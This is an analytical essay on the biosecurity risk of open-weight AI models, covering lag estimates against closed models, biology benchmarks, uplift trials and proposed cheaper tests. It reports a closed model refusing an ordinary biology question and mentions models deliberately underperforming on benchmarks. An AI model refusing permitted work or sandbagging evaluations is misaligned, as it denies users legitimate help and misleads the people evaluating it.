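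Nine days before the recount appeared, SecureBio had published an essay calling the tacit-knowledge barrier a myth, and Mak co-wrote both. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the recount, and anyone with access to the notebooks should be able to do so.

### When open models passed the tested level

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that the best open model was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. He counted from 1 September, when Claude Fable 5.1 became the first closed model to reach the score of the open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot.

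The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until somebody releases a better open model. Other major open models were about two to six months behind at launch. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind.

Adding 93 days to the release dates of the models used in Active Site's trial gives a first estimate of when open models matched them. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, so an open model should have matched it around 18 July, while participants were still in the laboratory. The same calculation gives late August for Claude Opus 4 and mid-September for the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

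But a gap measured in December 2026 may not apply to 2025. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability, and its scores allow a direct check of whether it does.

| Model | Type | Released | Score (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Closed, in the trial | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 (144.2–154.3) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed, in the trial | 22 May 2025 | 143.4 (140.4–150.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed, in the trial | 17 June 2025 | 146.7 (143.8–153.4) |
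| Qwen3-235B | Open | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 (142.3–153.0) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 (143.3–152.5) |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 (145.1–154.6) |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 (148.4–159.3) |

By these scores, an open model had passed Claude Opus 4 by July 2025, before the trial ended. Open models had passed all three closed ones by 27 January 2026, a few weeks before Active Site published its results. That was more than nine months after o3's release, about three times the first estimate. The intervals overlap heavily, so open models may have caught up as early as July 2025 or as late as the spring of 2026. By April, Kimi K2.6 was more than 4 points above o3.

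On a general measure, the trial's upper limit of 6.9 percentage points had stopped applying to the best open models at about the time the limit became public. It may still apply to weaker ones such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, which scores 140.8, below all three closed models in the table.

The results from 2024 went out of date sooner. Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind by Raschka's measure when it launched in July 2024. The lag would have been more than a year if the original GPT-4, released in 2023, had already matched its score. An open model had therefore overtaken the original GPT-4 within six months of the publication of OpenAI's 100-participant study.

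### Is the gap the same in biology?

A general index averages many abilities, so an open model can be close behind on average but far behind in the one that matters for misuse. The measured gap also depends on the tests. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. If so, public scores make open models look closer to the leading closed models than they are.

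The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on how researchers define catching up. Epoch AI found that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* points out that this estimate counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed one in at least 5% of repeated resamplings of the data. A stricter rule would give a longer gap.

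The newsletter adds that companies keep some of their best models private, which would also make the true gap longer. This affects how early a company could warn about a coming danger, but it matters less for marginal risk because an attacker can't use an unreleased model.

The few direct comparisons in biology have had mixed results. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a benchmark on understanding and changing laboratory protocols, the Claude Opus and GPT models did better than open models on staining and imaging tasks, perhaps because they handle pictures better. A novice may need that ability to work out what went wrong with a dish of cells. Models generally did worse on tasks that required tacit knowledge or an expert's sense of the best approach.

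A blog post, *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), gives a contrary example. An expert molecular biologist wrote a research question about preparing clinical samples and graded the answers. Two open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 85%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. Kimi K3 also scored 75% at a lower effort setting, so the setting made as much difference as the choice of model. One question graded by one person is far too little evidence to show that open models lead in biology.

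The newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer the question, so an open model was more useful to that user regardless of benchmark results. 1a3orn argued in 2023 that closed models would give much of the same help as open ones. But if closed models now refuse more ordinary biology questions, open models add more help by comparison, and the marginal risk of releasing them is higher. The refused questions may not be the ones most useful to an attacker, though, since RefusalBench found that frequent refusals did not reliably indicate that a model could tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

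### Direct tests of open models are rare

Developers could avoid much of this guesswork by testing the open model itself. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI reported that it had trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology before releasing it, and found it still weaker than o3. Few developers seem to do anything comparable. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four approaches to evaluation suited to the particular risks of open weights, and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

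This doesn't show that the other 36 families were dangerous. Many may be too weak to matter, and a developer can fall short of a new standard without having released anything harmful. Both sides still argue from studies of older closed models partly because, for most open releases, there is no suitable test of the model itself to cite.

Even a good test of a model's ability doesn't measure the risk of releasing it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adds a multiplier for how people access the model, which is set at 1 for a public API and can be higher for open weights. The paper illustrates this approach for cyberattacks, using assumed values. For biology, it concludes that there is too little evidence to support a numerical threshold. Anyone who applies a result from a closed model to an open one is therefore assuming a value for this multiplier, usually without saying so.

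Many biology tests have also become too easy. Ho and Berg warned in their 2025 analysis for Epoch AI that models had rapidly reached top scores on the well-documented public benchmarks, including ones designed to capture practical laboratory skill. In the August 2026 RAND research report *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues worked out which tasks still distinguish one model from another. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability.

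In the simplest version of that method, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)). Two models whose abilities differ by one unit might succeed 98% and 99% of the time on a question far below their level, but 38% and 62% of the time on a question near it. An easy question can therefore make an open model look equal to a more capable closed one.

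Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks were no longer informative, but that a set of harder ones still showed differences between the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which counts against the idea that models are only getting better at things they could already do. These difficult tasks should matter more for real-world risk, but that link is still theoretical.

### Linking a trial to cheap tests

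Jasper Götting of SecureBio, quoted in *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, has proposed a way to supply that link. A large uplift trial costs millions of dollars and is out of date when the next model appears. Götting wants researchers to use each trial to find "correlates of uplift", results from cheap tests that predict how much a model helps people. Similarly, once a large trial has shown that antibody levels correlate with protection, vaccine researchers use those levels to judge a new version of the vaccine.

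Researchers would first record in detail how trial participants used the models and where they failed. They would then find or write benchmark questions about the same steps, and check whether the models that did better on the questions had also helped people more. If so, they could use the questions to test every new model, including open models before their weights are released. Götting estimates that this would cost about a tenth as much as a trial.

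The choice of DNA pieces in Active Site's trial looks like a good task for testing open models, because it has a right answer and needs no laboratory, and the notebooks show who got it wrong. Researchers could give an open model the task many times, with both clear and clumsy prompts, and count how often it recommends a workable approach.

But showing that a cheap test predicts uplift takes several trials. One trial gives a single comparison between models and the internet, and a straight line fits any two results, so a second trial wouldn't be enough to test the prediction. Comparing models within Active Site's trial doesn't solve this, because participants chose which model to use, and those who preferred Claude may have differed from those who preferred o3.

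Active Site is working on this problem. MATS's *Active Site*, a description of research projects for a fellowship programme, mentions a new study of novices in 2026. One proposed project would use data from this and earlier studies to estimate how participants might have done with a different model, then check the estimates against real results that had been held back. Another would build a simulation of the laboratory. A person or an AI agent would choose a step, and the simulation would return an outcome based on what happened when real participants did something similar.

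The simulation would be quick to run on each new model, and the plan to check it against a physical laboratory is sensible. But the simulation can only draw on what earlier participants tried. If a newer model suggests an approach that none of them used, there is no record of how often novices succeed with it, even though a warning would be most useful in that case.

Safety work already uses fixed tests. SecureBio, for example, put four sets of questions to an unreleased model and reported strong reasoning but blind spots on topics with both peaceful and harmful uses. Götting accepts that benchmarks can fail, for example because testers may not get the best out of a model or because the model may deliberately underperform. He argues that waiting for a full trial has downsides too, which is a good reason to act on fixed tests but doesn't make them more accurate.

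### The case for keeping old null results

If the physical work is what stops people, a null result from 2025 could still hold for models that are much better at biology, because better written advice doesn't provide a laboratory, materials or manual skill. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, and most people with a workable approach to the DNA task still failed. Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

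In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, the SecureBio essay from October, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, since 55% of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, but that success without AI also leaves less room for a model to help.

Automation can also lower physical barriers, independently of any advice a model gives. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. A user needs less practical skill there than at an ordinary bench. But people still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some of the breakdowns. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells, and Turner notes that the work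 doesn't show that novices could do anything dangerous with the laboratory.

Defences also improve. In 2026, OpenAI began giving vetted developers of biological defences access to a specialised life-sciences model, and its foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for biology and three other areas. These are plans and early programmes, so nobody can yet count them as a reduction in risk. If open models are three months behind, defenders with early access to closed models have about three months to prepare, which is a short time to build a system that screens DNA orders or detects outbreaks. But defences also build up over years, and an uplift study that compares two groups in a supplied laboratory can't measure them.

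Supporters of open release also have a fair complaint about procedure. New models come out faster than anyone can run a large trial. If null results stop counting once a better model appears, even a large, well-run trial could not reassure anyone, because the evidence critics demanded would always be out of date by the time it arrived.

A better rule would be to rely on a null result only until the reason for it no longer holds. If participants got correct advice and then contaminated their cells, the result should stand until something changes in the laboratory work, such as cheap access to automation. If they used the wrong DNA pieces because a model recommended them, it should stand until a model reliably recommends the right ones. After such a change, the result is no longer reassuring, but it isn't evidence of danger either, so somebody needs to run a new trial.

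The same rule should apply to alarming results. Zhang and colleagues found a large uplift compared with using the internet in 2025. As search engines add more AI, the measured uplift from a given model will shrink, even though people without special access will be able to do more than before.
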